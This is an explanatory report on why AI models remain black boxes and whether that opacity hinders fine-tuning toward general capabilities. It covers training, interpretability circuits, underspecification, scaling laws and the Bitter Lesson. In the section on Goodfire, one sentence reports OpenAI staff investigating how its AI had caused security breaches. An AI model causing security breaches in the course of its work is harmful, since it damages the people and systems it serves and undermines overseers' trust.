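# Why AI models remain black boxes, and how much this hinders fine-tuning them toward general capabilities

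## What can and cannot be seen inside a trained model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do many tools for writing software or translating documents. What a model does depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers, so no person chooses them. Developers can read every weight but cannot yet fully explain what the weights compute, which is why people often call AI models black boxes.

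Researchers disagree about whether this ignorance hinders efforts to build broadly capable models, particularly through fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use terms loosely, especially "black box" and "general". Knowing how a model is made makes these terms easier to clarify.

### From random numbers to an assistant

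A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of small calculating units called neurons, with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one neuron's output counts in the next. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function. Nearly all current models are based on a type of network called the transformer, and in the original transformer this function replaces negative totals with zero. Each calculation is simple, but a model performs an enormous number of them. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, built by a group of Swiss public institutions, that have 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

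Training starts from random weights, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the network's output is noise at first. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The program compares this prediction with the actual next token. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each weight would have made that token more probable, and makes all those changes together. The program repeats these steps with more text, and the first generation of Apertus models went through 15 trillion tokens in this way.

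No step in the training procedure mentions grammar, arithmetic or geography. If the text contains the line "17 + 25 = 42", weights that carry out addition will predict the "42", and so will weights that merely store that line. Training pushes towards whatever lowers the error, and developers can't tell from the lower error which kind of weights they have. Researchers and companies agree that developers don't specify what a model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that the company designs the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge from them. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that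 developers are "sort of growing" a model.

A usable model takes several rounds of training. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text (and sometimes images or sound) from a vast and varied collection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that the resulting base model completes text and does not follow instructions, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

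Here, fine-tuning means any further training of the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the model comes closer to reproducing them. The examples may show helpful replies or come from a specialist field. Bengio and colleagues mention a general model trained further on a large set of radiological images.

In preference training, people or another model compare answers and mark the better one. The training target is then a ranking of answers instead of a single curated answer, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. Developers can train a second network to predict these judgements and use its scores to adjust the model. They can also skip the second network and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from the pairs of answers themselves, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026)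 explains.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. The score may come from a network that predicts human judgements, in which case reinforcement learning is a form of preference training. It may also come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a calculation is correct.

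The smaller Apertus 1.5 model went through the whole training sequence. It began as the finished first-generation model and was trained on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. Next came supervised fine-tuning, with an extra round for long documents, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, preference training, and a last round that fitted the model to a published charter of principles. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including ways of letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

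### Two senses of "black box"

Someone who uses a model through a website sees only the text they send and the text they get back. The weights, training data and intermediate calculations stay on the company's machines, so the model is a black box in the sense that the company restricts access to it. Xu and colleagues note that the most capable models are available only through interfaces of this kind.

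Outsiders can inspect some models more fully than others. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 models from 17 families. For 27 of them, the developers released the weights but little of the material used to produce them. For the other 14, they also gave substantial access to code and data, or enough information for outsiders to attempt a reproduction. A researcher with only the weights can observe the model's computations without knowing what data it was trained on.

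In the other sense, a model can be a black box even to people with full access to it. Bengio and colleagues use "black box" to mean that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, because a model spreads its information over a great many neurons and has billions or trillions of weights. Apertus is a black box only in this sense. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can download its weights, intermediate versions from training, the training code, and the recipes for preparing the data, but publishing these materials does not show what its 70 billion weights compute.

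Henry (2026) rejects the second use of the phrase. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post, the self-described armchair researcher argues that "AIs are black boxes" confuses two claims, that nobody can look inside and that nobody fully understands what is there. He would reserve the term for the first, which is a limit of access. He compares models to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 nerve cells biologists mapped completely in the 1980s and whose wiring they still argue about. His point about vocabulary seems right, but developers still have a complete wiring diagram without an agreed account of what it does.

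Opacity here means having a model's weights and activations (the numbers it produces internally while processing a particular input) without an adequate explanation of what they compute. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on how to define explanation in AI, ties a model's interpretability to the mechanisms "relevant to a question". Opacity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what somebody wants to know. For example, a developer may have a good explanation of how a model closes a quotation mark but none of how it drafts a contract.

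### One prompt, followed through

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a web page for inspecting small open models, shows the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as eleven tokens: a start-of-text marker, the word "Fact", a colon, and the eight remaining words. The correct continuation is "Austin".

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list what the model computes on the way there. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding. The lists then pass through the layers, and every layer does two things to them. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so that something about "Dallas" can reach the final "is". Then the layer's neurons work on each position separately. Both results go onto a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

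*r*(*i*) = *r*(*i* − 1) + *a*(*i*) + *m*(*i*)

Here *r*(*i*) is the running total after layer *i*, *a*(*i*) is what attention added and *m*(*i*) is what the neurons added. After the last layer, the model converts the total at "is" into one score for every token in its vocabulary, which had 131,072 tokens in the first Apertus models. If the model answers correctly, "Austin" has the highest score.

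A developer can save all of this. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, she can also split the final result into the contribution of each part, apart from some rescaling along the way. She can therefore know that a particular neuron in a particular layer raised the score for "Austin" by a certain amount without knowing why. The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital of Texas, or it may have produced "Austin" without identifying the state, because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" appear close together in so many documents.

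To choose between them, she has to find something in the record that stands for Texas. The obvious place to look is a neuron, which has one activation for each token. Barez and colleagues give the ideal case: a neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which shifts the output towards blue things when a researcher raises it by hand. That would be a neuron for blue. Real neurons often respond strongly to several things that look unrelated, and the name for these is polysemantic neurons. (One proposed cause, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.)

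Researchers therefore look for features as well. A feature is a concept or property that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be faint or strong. Barez and colleagues say that a candidate feature's strength should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing its strength should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Even a feature that meets both criteria may not be the only way the model represents the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less inclined to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has identified.

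A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. One example comes from small models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero, to make them easier to read. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. In one model, two neurons in the first layer produce one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. In a later layer, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, and the model predicts the matching mark. This circuit still worked when OpenAI's researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The circuit explains the behaviour almost completely, but the behaviour is simple, the models are much smaller than the leading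 ones, and OpenAI says that large parts of the small models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Arora and colleagues studied questions like the Dallas one in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found small groups of neurons that encode the separate steps, including the step from a city to its state. Altering those neurons changed the model's answer, which is evidence that this model, at least, reaches its answer through Texas.

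Much of what happens inside a model still cannot be seen. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can find one genuine causal path and miss others, so the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" may also be at work. Arora and colleagues note that the parts of a circuit and the links between them can change with the input, so an explanation of one sentence may not cover a rewording of it. The analysis also takes a lot of work. *Circuit Tracer* draws such explanations as graphs, and the AI company Anthropic helped release the tools for making them in 2025. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports a graph with 1,305 nodes and 54,984 links for the six words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in one of Google's small models. An experienced person needs about two hours to analyse a single prompt, according to an estimate cited in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe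 prompting*.

### What "general" means, and the interpretability gap

In this report, a general capability is an ability that carries over to tasks and situations unlike those in training. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, "general-purpose AI", for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The two often go together, but a model might perform a thousand tasks because it was trained on examples of each, and have little ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

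A high score on one test also doesn't establish a general capability. In the earlier example, a model that stored "17 + 25 = 42" and a thousand lines like it will do as well as a model that adds, as long as the test uses only those lines. Their results will differ on sums the first model hasn't stored. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a single copy of a test's questions in the pretraining text was enough to inflate the score. Bengio and colleagues note that models can also use shortcuts to reach correct answers on multiple-choice tests.

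Behavioural testing judges a model by its outputs alone, so it cannot distinguish between two models that give identical answers to every test question, even if one uses a method that generalises and the other uses a trick that will fail on different questions. Better questions help, but to write questions unlike the training material, a tester has to know what that material was. Secrecy about training data therefore makes an opaque model even harder to understand. Apertus's developers can search their training data, but an outsider testing a commercial model usually has no access to the data it was trained on.

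Barez and colleagues define the interpretability gap as the disparity between what models do (their capabilities and behaviours) and what people understand about how they do it (their internal mechanisms). The gap can grow even while understanding improves, if capability improves faster, and they think it risks widening as models scale. The definition leaves open whether the gap hinders developers. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer largely untested, and evidence is also needed to show that the gap hinders work on capability.

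### Three questions in place of one

Asking whether opacity "blocks" general capabilities can mean at least three things, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

The claim that opacity hinders fine-tuning can mean that opacity stops developers from building general abilities at all. If so, fine-tuning at labs that cannot explain their models should keep producing narrow skills that carry over little to other tasks.

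Opacity can stop developers from choosing which abilities they get. A team that fine-tunes a model for careful medical reasoning might get that reasoning, a reassuring tone that scores just as well, or the reasoning plus an unintended change elsewhere. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) expresses the hope that understanding models could move their design from trial and error towards principled engineering. Developers who rely on trial and error may still produce a very capable model, but with less control over what kind of model it is.

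Opacity can also stop developers from knowing what they have built. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, so they have to find out afterwards, mostly by testing. Tests can reveal an ability, but Barez and colleagues point out that no number of them can confirm that one is absent.

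## The view that missing understanding holds back general capabilities

Some researchers think opacity does more harm than keeping developers ignorant of what they have built. They say it stops developers from aiming at general abilities, so that a model becomes general only through luck or sheer quantity of training. The argument has four steps:

1. Training pushes a model's outputs towards the training data, by whatever computation gets them there.
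2. Many sets of weights, which carry out different computations, fit the same data equally well.
3. Those computations can give different outputs on inputs unlike the training data, and a general capability has to carry over to exactly such inputs.
4. A developer who cannot tell which computation the model has learned therefore cannot steer training towards the one that generalises.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to pick the larger of two numbers, using pairs such as (3, 8), (2, 5) and (4, 7). By accident, she has collected only pairs in which the larger number comes second. A model that compares the numbers will get every pair right, and so will a model that repeats the second number. Both will also score 100% on any pairs she sets aside for a test, because the larger number comes second in those too. But given (9, 4), the first model answers 9 and the second answers 4.

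She can add pairs in which the larger number comes first, which rules out repeating the second number. But a model that compares only first digits still passes, and it would answer 9 to (9, 12). New examples remove the shortcuts she has thought of. If she could see which rule the model was using, she would know which examples to add, or that she needed none.

One reply is that training may favour simple computations anyway. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers widely believe in such a bias but have described it precisely only in very specific settings. The bias wouldn't help this developer, since repeating a number is simpler than comparing two.

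### Equal scores, different models

The argument draws heavily on *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar failure, in which the data favour the wrong pattern. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in those pictures, so training on them favoured models that used it. An underspecified procedure could have returned a good model, but arbitrary details of the training run determine which model it returns.

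Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model describes the number of infected people, *I*, by the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*S*/*N*)*I* − *I*/*D*

where *N* is the population, *S* the number of people who can still catch the disease, *β* the rate of transmission and *D* the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore reveal that difference and nothing else about the two quantities. A disease with *β* = 2.25 and *D* = 0.5 grows at 0.25 a day, and so does one with *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 20. By the same equations, the first peaks with about 0.6% of the population infected at once and the second with about 53%. D'Amour and colleagues likewise show two fits that match the early data identically and forecast peaks orders of magnitude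 apart. More case counts from the same early weeks would not decide between them. Epidemiologists bring in knowledge from elsewhere, such as how the virus behaves in patients.

They then looked for the same ambiguity in neural networks. They pretrained the language model BERT five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. The researchers also tested the models on examples where shortcuts fail, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. Scores on most of these tests varied far more, and a model's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank on the word-overlap test. Fifty copies of an image classifier behaved similarly. Their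 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

Newer models still show the effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-transcription model six times from identical weights, changing only the seed. Error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that did best on the first set did worst on the second. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-weight model three times to reason in Greek. The differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length, but the quality of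 their reasoning varied.

These experiments are good evidence that models with equal scores can compute their answers differently, but they don't show that a developer has to look inside a model to get the right computation. D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing explicitly for the required behaviour and finding ways to constrain training, and a developer can do much of both from outside the model. More varied data can help as well. Ginjala and colleagues mainly measured gaps in error rates between groups of speakers. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech made their results depend more on the seed, whereas using 960 hours of more varied speech reduced that dependence but did not eliminate it.

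Chance may also matter less in large models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. Those of the larger models later converged again, but those of the smaller models did not. Simon and colleagues review evidence that models' internal representations also become more similar as models grow and improve, though the degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure. If large models all reach much the same solution, pretraining depends less on chance than proponents of the argument assume. But that shared solution could still be a shortcut, and the speech models differed after fine-tuning even though they started from the same weights.

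### The case for intentional design

Unlike D'Amour and colleagues, Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting models, concludes that a lack of fundamental science now limits AI, as it has limited every other engineering discipline. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, describes current training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, evaluate it, change the data or the training objective in ways they hope will work, and train again. They find out what a change did only afterwards. McGrath calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket" and compares it to open-loop control, in which a machine runs without measuring its own results, as a toaster on a timer does. He wants training to work more like a thermostat, which measures and corrects as it goes.

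McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time, because both changes make the training text more probable. McGrath breaks down the change that one such text would make to the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Some of the affected features concern maths, some concern pirates, and others are incidental, such as a feature for phrases that begin with "So". At present a developer has to accept all these changes or none, but intentional design would let her keep the maths changes and discard the pirate ones.

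Deleting the pirate features from the update doesn't work, because the model learns the style in another way. McGrath says that other algorithms avoid this problem. He also concedes that a developer could solve this case without looking inside the model, for instance by writing each solution with and without pirate speech and using preference training. But the developer would have to notice the pirate speech first, and any large collection of text contains a vast number of unintended patterns. Developers currently try to make their data large and varied enough for these patterns to cancel out. In reinforcement learning they can't read the data beforehand, because the model produces it during training.

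One objection comes from what AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson, the observation that methods relying on ever more computation have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge. McGrath answers that he wants to spend additional computation on working out what each example teaches, not write rules into models by hand. He sees many unexplored options between accepting any program that gives the right outputs and writing the program oneself. This seems a fair answer in principle, but the approach will succeed in practice only if the additional computation achieves more than it would as ordinary training. McGrath says that the company's techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours.

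Goodfire has a large financial interest in the argument. In the same month, it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion to design models with interpretability. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, and that the two companies talked while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire's researchers will now analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, for debugging and for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This suggests that a leading developer values the tools, but it's weaker evidence that they lead to general abilities, since OpenAI's stated reasons concern control.

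### Alchemy and steam engines

People without a product to sell had the same dispute years earlier. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, said "machine learning has become alchemy" in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2017. He was complaining that practical success had run far ahead of understanding. His follow-up post with Benjamin Recht, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), gives an example close to underspecification: just changing the order in which software adds up numbers can lead training to a dramatically different solution.

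Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, found the charge insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always come before their theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine thermodynamics, and the aeroplane aerodynamics. He also thought it dangerous to demand theory first. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees, even though they often worked. A critic quoted by VentureBeat later objected to LeCun's comparison, arguing that past engineers could build on natural science, whereas deep learning started from a metaphor about the brain.

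Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that more mathematics was the answer and granted that alchemical methods speed up the work. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun knew by intuition. On this account, missing understanding slows researchers down, which is a milder complaint than saying it puts general capabilities out of reach.

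In October 2026, Dean Ball again compared AI models to steam engines in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He writes that developers steer models by poking and prodding them without knowing why it works, much as people long knew that steam engines worked without knowing how. Scientific inquiry eventually produced thermodynamics, and Ball hopes research into models' inner workings could do something similar, though he considers that research very far from finished.

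The history supports LeCun on one point, that the lack of a theory did not stop engineers from making useful steam engines. They built, sold and improved them for about a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824. But the theory then revealed a limit that tinkering had not. No engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 100 °C and 20 °C can convert at most about 21%. Engineers could now see how far they were from the limit and that hotter steam would raise it. Simon and colleagues describe the same order of events in flight, where trial and error produced aeroplanes and aerodynamic theory then made better ones possible.

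The analogy with steam engines is weakest for general capabilities. A mine owner could measure what he wanted from an engine, the water it pumped for each ton of coal, so engine builders had a reliable signal to guide their trial and error. AI developers have such a signal only for the tasks they test. A general capability includes performance on tasks that nobody has tested, so two models with the same test score may not be equally good. Lack of understanding could therefore hinder AI developers more than it hindered Watt.

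### What the view predicts

If missing understanding holds capability back, better understanding should yield abilities that more data and computing power do not. Goodfire's essay predicts that models will learn from a few sentences of expert feedback, which carry far more information than a score or a preference between two answers, and that developers will get far more out of their computing power. Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to improve performance with the same data and computation. They cite some gains already made, including formulas that guide how much computation to spend and rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. But those gains came from studying the training process, and developers can use them without knowing what any particular model has learned.

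A fair test would give two teams the same pretrained model, data and computing budget, but let only one team see which computations fine-tuning was strengthening. If the view is right, that team's model will do better on tasks unlike those in training, and the other team will not catch up by buying more data and chips. If the other team could catch up that way, a lack of understanding would make general capabilities more expensive to build but would not prevent anyone from building them.

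## The view that general capabilities come without understanding

Other researchers expect the team with more data and chips to catch up, even if nobody on it can see what fine-tuning is strengthening. They think general abilities appear once a general training method gets enough computation, whether or not anyone can explain the resulting model.

The best-known argument for this view is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which McGrath tries to answer in Goodfire's essay. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, traces the pattern through 70 years of AI research and attributes it to the falling cost of computation. During a typical research project the available computation looks fixed, so researchers can improve a system only by building in more of their own knowledge. Over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, and a system full of hand-made rules usually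 can't use it well.

His first example is chess. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by a US defence research agency in the 1970s, some entrants drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Researchers in computer vision wrote detectors for edges and simple solid shapes, and later discarded them for neural networks.

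Sutton's second conclusion bears more directly on opacity. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to find that complexity itself. A system built this way will contain much knowledge that its developers did not put there and that people may be unable to interpret.

Sutton's cases don't all support the idea that understanding is unnecessary. The programmers of Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, beat human knowledge of chess with a machine whose search and scoring methods they understood. The neural networks for speech and images are better evidence for the idea. But researchers in all of these fields, like the builders of steam engines, could measure what they wanted, such as a win or a correctly transcribed word.

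### What a scaling law predicts

By the early 2020s, developers could estimate in advance what more computation would buy them. They used scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that give a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an especially influential one in 2022:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

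Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the loss, where lower is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

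A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, has a size penalty of 0.183 and a data penalty of 0.163, so its predicted loss is 2.04. With ten times as many weights and the same text, the size penalty falls to 0.083 and the predicted loss to 1.94, but training takes about ten times as much computation.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from the plots in Hoffmann's paper, refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants. Their version predicts losses of 2.07 and 1.97 for the same two models. The gain from the larger model is still 0.10, but the floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement beyond the larger model (about 0.16 instead of 0.25).

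Both versions predict only average error. A loss of 2.04 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13%, and a loss of 1.94 means about 14%. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the larger model can write a working program. A new ability may hardly affect the loss. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answers a probability of 1% to giving them 99%. It has learned to add, but its loss has fallen by only ln(99)/1000, or about 0.005, which is about a twentieth of the difference between the two models above.

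OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a late-2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, illustrates this with the log-perplexity, or loss, of several of the company's base models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started solving open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. Pachocki measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, so the numbers aren't comparable with Hoffmann's, which concern ordinary text.

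Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, and says he doesn't know what they will be. This is a very clear statement, from someone in a position to know, of the view that OpenAI gets broad abilities nobody selected when it lowers one number.

There are reasons to be careful about using perplexity to measure capability, though. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. He also asks how much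 of the link between perplexity and mathematical ability is causal, since everything about these models improves over time. Changes in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may also explain part of the shape of its curve.

Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test and got 0.819, which Microsoft describes as close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the view, because if two companies can separately reach similar performance, it probably depends more on the general recipe than on any special insight into one model.

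### Capability and interpretability since 2023

Perplexity doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining, so tests of finished models are a better record of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many such tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. GPT-5.2 reached 153 in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen to about 168 by November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2.

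Together with OpenAI's perplexity figures, this record suggests that capability gains don't come from pretraining alone. GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, though its base model predicted text only about as well as GPT-4's. Most of that gain must have come after pretraining, much of it from reinforcement learning. So the strongest evidence that developers can raise capability without understanding their models comes partly from fine-tuning.

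Interpretability didn't keep up in those years. Arora and colleagues found neurons for the step from Dallas to Texas in Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 115 on the Epoch AI index, lower than GPT-4 scored in 2023. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then its leading method for reading models. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. He was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" in 5 to 10 years. By April 2025 the best models had gained about 20 points since GPT-4, and they gained over 25 more in the next year and a half.

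A rising index could still mean that models are getting better at the kinds of question developers train them on. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain this way. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. No proof existed before, so no model could have memorized one from its training text. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step.

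A mathematician can rely on the proof without knowing how Claude found it, because Lean would reject any false step. Few other kinds of work have a checker like that. Legal contracts, medical diagnoses and decisions about which experiment to run next don't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index.

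### Where better algorithms came from

Developers bought more chips and also found training methods that achieve more with the same computation. If those methods had come from understanding what trained models compute, that would seriously weaken the view.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined algorithmic improvements made between 2017 and 2023. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer without the improvement would have to increase computation to get the same result. By their extrapolation, the improvements together were worth a factor of about 3,360. Two of them account for a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the rest for a factor of about 2.6.

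One of the two changes was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was the shift towards smaller models and more text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, which lowered the loss for the same training cost. Their formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training cost grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the same money would have paid for a model with 52.5 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens, which has a predicted loss of 1.96.

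Both changes help more as the amount of computation grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how smaller developers catch up with larger ones, describes such changes as raising the exponent in the scaling law. Suppose the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/*C*^0.10 with an old method and 1/*C*^0.11 with a new one, where *C* is computation, and the two do equally well at *C* = 1. To match the new method at a larger *C*, the old one needs *C*^1.1 units of computation, which is *C*^0.1 times as much. That factor is about 4 at a million units and about 16 at a trillion.

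A researcher with a small budget could therefore test the better method, see no benefit and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growth in computation, more than the passing of time, may explain most algorithmic progress. If that's right, researchers in this field found good ideas largely because they could run large experiments.

This result is fairly recent and reversed an earlier one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted several statistical models to the available data and judged changes in the exponents negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the measurements of Gundlach and colleagues but proposes a different explanation for them. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up and needed them. If so, a field short of chips might have found different improvements, so the history doesn't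 show that large experiments are the only source of good ideas.

Neither of the two big changes required anyone to explain what a trained model was doing inside. Hoffmann and colleagues trained many models, recorded the losses and fitted a curve.

Mathematical insight has also improved training. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, a new rule for turning errors into weight changes, called Muon, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It came from original research on Newton–Schulz orthogonalization, which evens out a weight change so that a few directions don't dominate it. This research was more than blind trial and error, but it is consistent with Sutton's essay, because Muon is a better general method for learning and contains no knowledge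 about language.

### Whether short explanations exist at all

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability has failed to give insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They think the field is built on a flawed assumption, because complex systems resist short mechanistic explanations. They therefore consider it a mistake to hope that such explanations will arrive later and improve models further.

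Models are hard to understand partly because of their size. A person can use an explanation only if it is far shorter than the thing it explains. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, which would take about 2,200 years to read at one per second without a break. Any explanation a person can grasp therefore leaves out nearly everything. An explanation can safely omit parts that hardly affect the behaviour, as when an engineer describes a pump without mentioning the paint, but it fails if the behaviour arises from a very large number of small contributions, none of which can be dropped. Sutton's remark about the complexity of minds suggests that capable models are like this.

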